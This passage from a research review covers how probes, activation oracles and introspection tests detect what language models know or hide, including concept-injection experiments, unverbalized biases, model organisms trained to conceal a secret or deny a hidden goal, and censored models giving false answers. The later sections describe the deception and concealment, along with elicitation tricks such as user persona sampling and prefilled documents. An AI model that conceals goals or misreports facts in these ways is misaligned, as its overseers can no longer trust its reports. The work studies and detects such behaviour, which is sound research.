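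*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) later turned the same idea into a method. It reconstructs the text from one activation, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the best version scored 0.63 on questions about the gist of a text and 0.62 on questions about details, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the best method that answers directly from activations. This is an improvement at recovering text, but the scoring compares answers with the original text, so it only tests for information that a reader could get from the text itself. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains one model to describe the activations of several others, relies on similar questions, such as those about a person's profession or the gist of a passage.

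### Three sets of invented people

To test for privileged information, researchers need facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues created such facts by inventing 72 people for their PersonaQA dataset, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on them. The verbalizer had no access to these texts. The researchers then gave the target only "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to supply the person's attributes.

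The three versions differ in how much can be guessed from a name. In the original, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the attributes at random, so he is from France and likes skiing. PersonaQA-Fantasy uses invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

| Dataset | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
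|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The table gives Llama's accuracy averaged over the six attributes. On the original dataset, LIT's accuracy on countries was 0.72, twice the control's, so it seemed to extract information that the control couldn't. But shuffling reduced that accuracy to 0.03, although the target had learned the same kind of facts.

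LIT's wrong answers show that its earlier success came from its own knowledge rather than the target's. When Li and colleagues gave LIT activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers about countries matched the original, unshuffled facts with an accuracy of 0.94. For example, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but LIT still gave the country his name suggests.

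Patchscopes did better than LIT on the shuffled people, mainly on sports (0.24) and board games (0.27). But Patchscopes had 32 attempts, and there are few common sports and board games to guess from. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only model the same number of attempts, it scored 0.19 on both, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success was probably lucky guessing.

### How much was there to find?

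The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy have several possible explanations. The target had learned many of the facts, since it completed sentences about the invented people correctly 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But it may not retrieve a person's favourite sport when it only reads the name, in which case the activations wouldn't contain the sport. The verbalizer may also be unable to produce a word like "Zephyrball", which it has never encountered. PersonaQA-Shuffled is fairer in this respect because its answers are ordinary words.

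A verbalizer may also miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can teach an activation oracle to ignore particular concepts even though the target model represents them. A verbalizer's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

Li and colleagues used a probe to check whether the target's activations contained the facts. They made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute, and trained the target on all of them. The probe learned from the activations for 160 people and predicted the attributes of the other 40. Its accuracy ranged from 0.18 for countries (about 7 of the 40 people) to 0.38 for foods (about 15). Random guessing among ten equally common values would give 0.10.

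These scores are modest, but the target itself completed only 20% of the sentences about countries correctly, which explains the probe's score there. On the other attributes, the target's accuracy was 0.78 to 0.97, yet the probe scored only 0.20 to 0.38. It seems that some information about these attributes is present when the target processes a name, but most of it is either absent at that point or in a form that a linear probe trained on 160 people can't use.

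The researchers also trained the verbalizer on the fantasy world before training it to read activations. LIT then averaged 0.24 over the six attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 0.35. When the researchers replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had never encountered the fantasy world, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero on this Llama, which had no information about that world. The verbalizers were answering from their own knowledge and would have described a belief that the target didn't hold.

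### Later results on PersonaQA

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) followed an earlier version of Li and colleagues' work and tried a more broadly trained reader on the same problem. The team built a shuffled dataset of 100 people and fine-tuned several models on it. Their oracles were trained on about a million examples, which included classification tasks, questions about a model's instructions, and predictions of the words around an activation. None of the examples came from a fine-tuned model.

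On open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", accuracy for the openly available models rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with the full training. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the amount of oracle training made no clear difference for that model. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given attribute, so always giving the same common answer would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles therefore seem to extract a little information that isn't in the text.

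It's unclear how well a perfect method for reading activations could do. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such brittle knowledge may not be robustly present in the activations. They also had too few people per attribute to train a probe for comparison.

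Yes-or-no versions of the test require particular care. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports that a published oracle scored 60% on PersonaQA's yes-or-no questions when it received no activations, so its lead over chance can't have come from the target model. The same post describes a reader with about 1/600 as many trained parameters, which fell to chance without activations. With them, it answered between 6.8% and 11.5% of the open questions correctly, depending on which text the activations came from.

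Later readers have improved on LIT's near-zero result for shuffled people, but the people, models and scoring differ, so the results can't be compared exactly. An accuracy of 14% may be enough to show that privileged information exists, though it's far too low for anyone to trust a particular answer.

### A text-only control that fails

These experiments suggest that tests of white-box detection should include a text-only control and use a task on which that control fails. If the control succeeds, an activation method's success may show only that the activations preserve the text. Ideally the control has the same text, question, training examples and general knowledge as the activation method, and lacks only the activations.

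A badly designed control can fail for irrelevant reasons, as PersonaQA shows. With Ministral on the original dataset, the text-only control named the right country for 3% of people and LIT for 100%. But the control often refused to answer or hadn't reached the answer after 20 tokens, and LIT's accuracy fell to 1% when the attributes were shuffled, so applying the rule mechanically would have given the activations too much credit.

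It's safer to use labels that differ between models on identical text, so that a control that reads only the text must fail. Li and colleagues propose a similar test, which is to find inputs to which the target and the verbalizer respond differently and check whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned model on the same prompt. If the two models had the same weights, the difference would be zero.

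The reader's own habits can still produce a correct description. In that study, each fine-tuned model had its own word that a correct description should mention. For one family of models, 40% of descriptions mentioned "book" when the right word was something else. A high hit rate for "book" therefore means little without a count of how often the word appears when it is wrong. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that evaluations also routinely run the reader without activations to show how much it contributes by itself.

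The hardest control to beat is a text-only reader with the target's own weights, because it computes the same activations when it reads the same text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested such a reader once, early in their project, by training a model on the oracle's tasks with all the preceding text in place of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they argue, oracles would be no better than text-only readers for monitoring a model. Oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, or for auditing a model whose weights differ from the reader's.

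### Cost and speed

The rule covers what a detector can detect but not how much compute it needs. Even where a text-only control succeeds, a probe can be worth using simply because it takes little compute.

A probe needs far less computation than a second copy of the model used as a judge. Llama 3.1 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a probe can score one token with about 8,000 additions and multiplications, using activations that the model computes anyway. The judge needs about two operations per weight, or 16 billion per token, which is roughly two million times as many. A probe at layer 15 of 32 can also score a token before the model has finished processing it, so a monitor could interrupt an answer while the model is still writing it.

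Methods that describe activations in words have much less of this advantage, since each description requires running a language model. Li and colleagues estimate that training LIT for Llama took about 72 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) and evaluating it on the feature-extraction tasks took another 9. Patchscopes required no training, but running its many combinations of layers took about 102 GPU-hours. The probes for PersonaQA-Fantasy took about one GPU-hour.

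## States a model cannot report

Activations can hold information that the text lacks, but there is no need to read them if the model gives the same information when asked. A model is unable to report a state if its activations encode the state but it fails to report it even when it honestly tries. The state may also affect the model's behaviour. Researchers can't directly check whether an attempt was honest, so they mostly use states that a model has no evident reason to hide.

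In one experiment, a model could not report which of nine sentences had altered activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences such as "The dog barks loudly." They added a vector to the activations of every token in one sentence and asked the model which sentence they had altered. The words stayed the same, so the model could not tell from the text. On the same trials, they used a linear probe to try to identify the sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

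OLMo's developers published copies saved throughout its training. In a copy from early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance for nine sentences. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The early copy had the information at the position where it had to answer, but its answers did not reflect it.

This gap is less impressive because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples. The probe also reached 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights, so an accurate probe shows only that the tampering left a trace, not that the model can use it. The result also depends on which layer is tampered with. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, so someone who had tested only layer 6 would have badly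 underestimated the model.

### Why an honest answer can fail

There are at least four reasons why a report might fail, and they call for different remedies.

| What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|
| The information does not reach the layers that produce the answer | Reading the activations where the information is |
| The model has no word for the state | Offering a list of options to choose from |
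| The model never learned to describe itself | Training it on questions about itself with known answers |
| Sampling hides a weak signal | Comparing the probabilities of the possible answers |

A model may be unable to report a state that appears only in a late layer. Layers run in a fixed order, so earlier layers can't use the state, and later tokens can pick it up only through attention in the layers that remain. Training also gives a model little basis for describing its own activations, because the text it learns from is full of people describing their thoughts but contains hardly any accurate descriptions of those activations. The self-report logit helps when a state makes a model slightly more likely to answer "yes" but the model still answers "no" almost every time.

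### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To test a model's self-reports, researchers need to know the correct answer, and one way is to create the state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations at the end of a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector that represents the concept.

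Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because injecting a concept such as bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and the model could then infer from its own words that something was wrong.

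Even at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on only about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one, so the reports depended on the injection. The vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no".

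Opus 4.1 reported injected concepts more often when the prompt explained the experiment. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Later training also matters, since none of the base models Lindsey tested distinguished real injections from control trials better than chance.

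### When the answer stays "no"

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker signals in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model about that exchange. Because they had fixed the text of the exchange in advance, the words gave no evidence of the injection. Information about it could reach the model's answer only through attention to the earlier tokens.

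They measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers. They also varied the background text in the prompt. One text explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table gives the results for four prompts that correctly described the injection. The figures for the filler and the poetic text come from *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about an earlier version of the same work. The last column converts the probabilities into self-report logits, on the assumption that "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability.

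| Background text | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in self-report logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.4 |
| Filler of the same length as the explanation | 0.8% | 4.8% | +1.8 |
| Explanation of access to earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% | +4.4 |
| Poetic text about salience and attention | 46.9% | 30.2% | −0.7 |

Without background text, it would take tens of thousands of sampled answers to distinguish 0.2% from 0.3%, but with the explanation a handful would be enough. Much of this model's apparent inability to report this state therefore came from the prompt and from judging the model by single answers.

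Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. When a concept was injected, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, approached 100% around layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The information was therefore still present a few layers before the output. They suggest the training that follows a model's initial learning from text may teach it not to claim unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

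Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the model could not name the injected concept without a list of options, but that a list helped. They gave it nine numbered concepts in random order and used the logit lens to read its choice at layer 62. With the most favourable prompt, this method identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

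It's hard to say which prompt gives a model a fair chance. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the average of the accuracies on injected and untouched trials ranged from 68% to 84%, with the highest score coming from meaningless filler text. A model could answer this question because the concept is active, without detecting any interference. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation that had helped Qwen so much lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot report a state.

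Injections can also shift a model's answer towards "yes" without any introspection. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections into Llama-3.1-8B raised the logit of "yes" even for questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" This general bias explained the entire shift on the question about injected thoughts. In Qwen, injections hardly affected factual questions with clear answers, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Anyone who uses the self-report logit as a detector needs control questions of this kind.

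### A learned denial

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of Gemma3-27B's default "no" to features in its later layers that promote a negative answer unless suppressed. An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress the "no" features. When this suppression is insufficient, the model does not report the concept.

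They then removed the direction in the model's activations that makes it refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, they trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations on every trial. This raised detection of concepts not included in the training by about 75 percentage points, without any false alarms.

The model evidently had most of what it needed to answer correctly. Whether the original failure counts as inability depends partly on the definition, because training had taught the model a habit of denial, though nothing suggests that it was concealing the injection to achieve anything. But post-training (the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant) does more than suppress correct answers. The base version of Gemma said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection.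 In OLMo, the ability to tell the difference first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Macar and colleagues also have some evidence about missing words. They measured how strongly each concept's vector promotes the concept's name as output. This correlated at 0.605 with a direction that separates the concepts Gemma tends to detect from those it tends to miss. But all 419 concepts in that comparison have single-token names, so the result provides little evidence about states that have no name.

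### What a correct "yes" reports

A model may correctly report that a concept was injected into it without having access to which concept it was. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. At the best layer for detection, the model reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should resemble that concept, but they did not.

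Even a model's report that something happened may not be specific to changes in its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulation of the prompt, and neither, Llama performed near chance. Its reports are consistent with sensitivity to anything unusual, so an investigator could not tell from a "yes" whether someone had interfered with its activations.

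Singh and colleagues also applied a text-only control to earlier evidence that models can monitor their own activations. In that work, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations, and the model learned to predict the labels from examples in its prompt. Classifiers that received only the representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the model did, so the model's success did not require access to its activations. When Singh and colleagues chose labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy dropped to about that of always giving the most common label.

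### Facts that a model ranks first but does not state

Developers train ordinary models to state facts but not to report injected vectors, so failures to report the vectors may be weak evidence about everyday knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models encode facts that they fail to express. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used a language model to grade them against the known answer, and added the known answer if it was missing.

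Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For a question $q$, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, and count how often the correct one gets the higher score:

$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" (Gekhman et al., 2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score, computed from its activations, ranks answers better than every external score, computed from its output probabilities. It measures ranking by pairing each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one and taking the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is the AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. The paper uses three external scores: the probability that the model generates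 the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model generates "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

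| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

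Across the three models, the probe's average score was 40% higher than that of the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it. For example, Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first.

Asking the model "is this correct?" recovers some of this knowledge. This method ranked answers better than the generation probabilities did for every model and every type of question, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. More elaborate prompts might narrow the gap further, since this method uses a single probability and doesn't let the model reason first. Some of the 40% may also come from training on labelled answers to other questions of the same four types, as with the probes that beat models' answers about annual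 reports.

When a model never generates a fact, the difficulty is more like a failure of recall than of recognition. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the candidates. A multiple-choice question might also bring out such a fact, but only someone who already suspects the answer would know to include it among the choices.

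### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Models are bad at describing their own behaviour, but training helps. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether a number would be even or what the second character would be. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 such questions raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. The improvement did not require a better prompt, which fits the idea that models fail partly because they never learned to describe themselves. Training models to report on themselves has since become its own research programme.

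Researchers disagree about what the trained models learned. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, and Llama still predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o did. They take this as evidence of privileged access. Song and colleagues (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that two models differ in their training data and in how they learn, so one may predict itself better for reasons unrelated to introspection. They found that models predict similar models better, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would explain.

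Song and colleagues tested models' judgements about language without training them for the task, so their negative result does not directly contradict the positive one. Binder and colleagues also partly answer the objection. They changed a trained model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, but did not train it on any new questions about itself. The model's predictions about its own behaviour still shifted towards the new behaviour. A description memorised from the earlier training would not have changed in this way.

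The model could still succeed by silently working out its answer and then reading off the second character. This would be a kind of privileged access, since another model would work out a different answer, but it wouldn't include access to what caused the answer. The trained models also failed on longer outputs such as stories, which are harder to work out in advance. So even if Binder and colleagues are right, a model that correctly predicts its decision on a loan may be unable to report what the decision depended on.

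### Finding unreported influences by changing the input

Some factors sway a model's decisions without appearing in its explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such factors that uses no activations. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. It rejected one, giving the applicant's debts as the reason, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It did not cite religion either time.

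One such pair proves little, because a model's decisions can vary by chance. A language model therefore reads 30 inputs, proposes factors that might matter, and rewrites many applications with each factor present and absent. Let $D^{+}$ be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the factor, and $D^{-}$ the number in which it approves only the version without it. For $n$ pairs, the effect is

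$$\Delta = \frac{D^{+} - D^{-}}{n}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the model's decision changes in one direction in 60 and in the other direction in 20, an effect of 4 percentage points. If the factor had no influence, each of the 80 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor an unverbalized bias if the imbalance is statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested, and the model cites the factor in at most 30% of the pairs where its decision changed. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair.

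Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured female candidates without citing gender, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. They also found influences that earlier bias studies had not looked for. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points.

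This work shows that models omit factors such as religion and gender, not that they are unable to report them, because nobody asked the models whether those factors had mattered. Some models mention such factors unprompted. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers, and GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, so a model that discusses a factor may still misreport its influence. The search also can't distinguish inability from deliberate concealment. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma to apply biases and hide them, the same test found 85% of them.

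Even a perfectly honest model might not be able to report whether religion affected a single decision. Religion changed Claude's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 pairs of applications, or about 93 more approvals for one version than for the other. It probably made no difference in most pairs, so "no" would usually be the correct answer. To identify the exceptions, the model would have to know what it would have decided on the other version, and its activations for the version it read may not contain that information. A tester can find out by running the model on both versions.

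These results contradict any general claim that only white-box methods can find what a model leaves out. To find an influence that comes from the input, an investigator needs permission to submit many pairs of applications and a good guess about what to vary. Even then, changing one factor can accidentally change others, and an automated quality check discarded 42% of the proposed factors. The method also averages over many decisions, so it cannot show which applicant lost a loan because of a name. Nor can it find a state that does not depend on the input, such as a vector someone added to the activations.

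## Facts a model will not report

A model is unwilling to report a fact if it states the fact under some conditions but withholds or denies it under others because of its training or the incentives in its prompt. "Unwilling" here describes behaviour, not feelings. The Gemma model that Arcuschin and colleagues instructed to hide its biases is an example, since it could presumably have repeated the instruction if the prompt had allowed it. A better question may get the answer from an unwilling model without anyone reading its activations.

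### Three models with secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three kinds of model organism, each on some examples in which the assistant uses a secret and others in which it refuses to reveal the secret.

- The word model, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never says the word.
- The instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with a second instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the coded instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but does not reveal it.
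- The gender model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answers as if every user were a woman (or, in another version, a man). When a user asks, it denies knowing.

The training data never state the secret word or the user's gender, so the models have to infer them from the examples. To check that they had, the researchers asked the word model for a hint about a word of its choice, and gave the gender model 400 two-option questions whose correct answer depends on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt. It is harder to establish that such a model believes what it was trained on.

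A second, smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender. It had five guesses at the instruction, and was scored on how similar its best guess was to the real one. Some exchanges began with an ordinary question (for the word model, a request for a hint), and the reply could contain clues. Others began with a direct demand for the secret, which the audited model usually refused.

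The auditor also received the results of various techniques. The white-box techniques included the logit lens, which lists the vocabulary entries most similar to an activation, and descriptions of active sparse autoencoder features. The most successful black-box technique, user persona sampling, makes the model write as the user. The prompt contains a refusal from the assistant and the start of the user's next message, such as "Yes, it's:", which the model completes. The idea is that the model learned to keep the secret as the assistant and may not keep it when writing as the user.

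| What the auditor received | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to an ordinary question | 42% | 24% | 52% |
| The same, with the best white-box technique | 85% | 49% | 85% |
| Reply to a direct question | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| The same, with the best white-box technique | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| The same, with user persona sampling | 7% | 97% | 98% |

For the word and the gender, the same white-box techniques did not help when the researchers applied them to the original models, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. But the rise from 42% to 85% does not prove that the activations contained information missing from the hints. The researchers had checked that the hints in the training data were good enough to identify the word, and the auditor had only 4 billion weights. A stronger auditor might have identified the word from the hints alone.

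The white-box rows also show the best technique for each column, which was not always the same one. Sparse autoencoder descriptions, for example, reached 87% on gender but 1.4% on the secret word. An auditor who did not know in advance which technique to trust would do worse than the table suggests. Among the black-box techniques, user persona sampling did best in all three columns.

### Refusing without calling up the secret

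White-box accuracy on the secret word fell from 85% for ordinary questions to 4% for questions that asked for the word directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. If the word is "gold", the model must represent gold in some way to give a good hint, but it only needs to recognise that someone is asking for the secret to refuse. If the activations do not contain the word at that moment, no technique can read it from them.

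This explanation applies mainly to the word model. For the other two models, the best white-box techniques did about as well on direct questions as on ordinary ones. They fell behind only because user persona sampling did so well.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* provides further evidence from versions of Qwen3-8B trained on the same kind of word game. Some versions learned to answer direct questions with a hint, and others learned to refuse them. The researchers trained an activation oracle only on the original model, then gave it activations from these versions' replies. For the words "book", "flag", "leaf" and "moon", the oracle recovered the word from 64% to 76% of the hinting models' replies to direct questions. It recovered the word from none of the refusing models' replies to direct questions, but from 32% to 44% of their replies to requests for hints.

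A simpler measurement that does not use the oracle gave a similar result. The researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from that of the refusing model and applied the model's output step to the difference. The secret word ranked between 2nd and 514th in a vocabulary of about 152,000 entries when the prompts asked for hints, but no higher than about 38,600th when they asked direct questions. Linear probes could still identify which word a model had learned, even from refusals, but they may have been detecting the individual fine-tuned model rather than the word.

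The training data can also make white-box techniques look better than they are. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on examples related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and white-box techniques became unrealistically effective on the word model. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation.

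White-box techniques have since improved. On the same direct questions, the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues reached 21% on the secret word, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box technique and 7% for user persona sampling. On the coded instruction, the oracles reached 59%, still far below user persona sampling's 97%.

### Censored models

A secret that researchers install in a few hours of fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies models whose developers trained them to withhold information for reasons other than research. Chinese developers train models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and these models often refuse questions about those subjects or give false answers.

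The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such topics, had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times, and kept the 100 questions with the lowest accuracy. A refusal counted as half accurate and a false statement as wholly inaccurate, so the selection favours questions that the model answers falsely over those it always refuses. The researchers used 10 of the questions to tune their methods and 90 to test them. To find out what a full answer would contain, they collected over 1,500 facts from the answers of the uncensored model GPT-4.1 mini and had another model check them.

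Nobody deliberately taught these models the facts, so the researchers had to show that the models knew them. The main evidence is that the models sometimes answer correctly. Over ten ordinary answers to each question, Qwen3-32B stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the figure was 26%. It rose to 73% after fine-tuning on honest answers about subjects unrelated to the censored topics, so the model must already have known the additional facts. For the remaining 27%, it is unclear whether the model did not know them or was still withholding them.

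Other methods needed no training. One put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. Another dropped the chat format and gave the model a document in which a censored AI gives an evasive answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to give a better one. On an honesty scale from 0 to 100, the document raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, from 15 to 83, and the 16 examples raised it to 77. For Qwen3-32B, filling the prompt with random conversations also helped, so these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty.

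Making the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked very well on the gender model, but here it reduced the share of facts that appeared in Qwen3-32B's output from 69% to 54%. An investigator who had tried only the method that worked best on the artificial secrets would have underestimated the model's knowledge.

### Asking a model to check its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested in two ways whether the models could recognise their false answers. In "classification", they showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. In "confession", they continued the conversation and asked the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. They compared both methods with GPT-4.1 mini as an uncensored judge, and with a linear probe trained on statements a model made when instructed to be either factual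 or false.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers a method flags and the share of truthful answers it does not flag. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored judge | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Classification by the censored model | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Confession by the censored model | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

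The larger model came within 6 percentage points of the uncensored judge at classifying its own answers. Some of the remaining gap may reflect ambiguous answers or a lack of ability rather than censorship. The probe, which takes less compute, matched classification on the smaller model but was 15 points worse on the larger one.

The smaller model's reports depended heavily on how the question was worded. It flagged 95.5% of its false answers when they appeared to come from another model, but only 20.5% when asked about its own conduct. Under the second wording it also wrongly flagged 51.6% of its truthful answers, a higher rate than for its false ones. The 51.6% figure is imprecise because the model gave few truthful answers.

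### Does a refusal justify reading activations?

In these results, several ways of asking get information from models that refuse a direct question. This weakens the argument that researchers must read a model's activations because the model will not reveal hidden information when asked. Researchers would have to try a good selection of these ways of asking before claiming that only white-box methods can reveal a fact.

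Even an ordinary follow-up question can reveal a goal that a model denies, if the investigator reads the probabilities of the possible answers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested eight model organisms trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Their detectors had to separate each model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it did not have. The median AUROC was 0.913 for the self-report logit, which is based on the answer probabilities, and 0.908 for the most elaborate probe.

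The same work also contains evidence for white-box methods. On the 90 censored questions, the self-report logit had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.96 for Qwen3.5 models, while probes reached at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Some of this gap may exist because only the probes were trained on labelled falsehoods. For Kimi K3, another Chinese model, the self-report logit reached 1.00.

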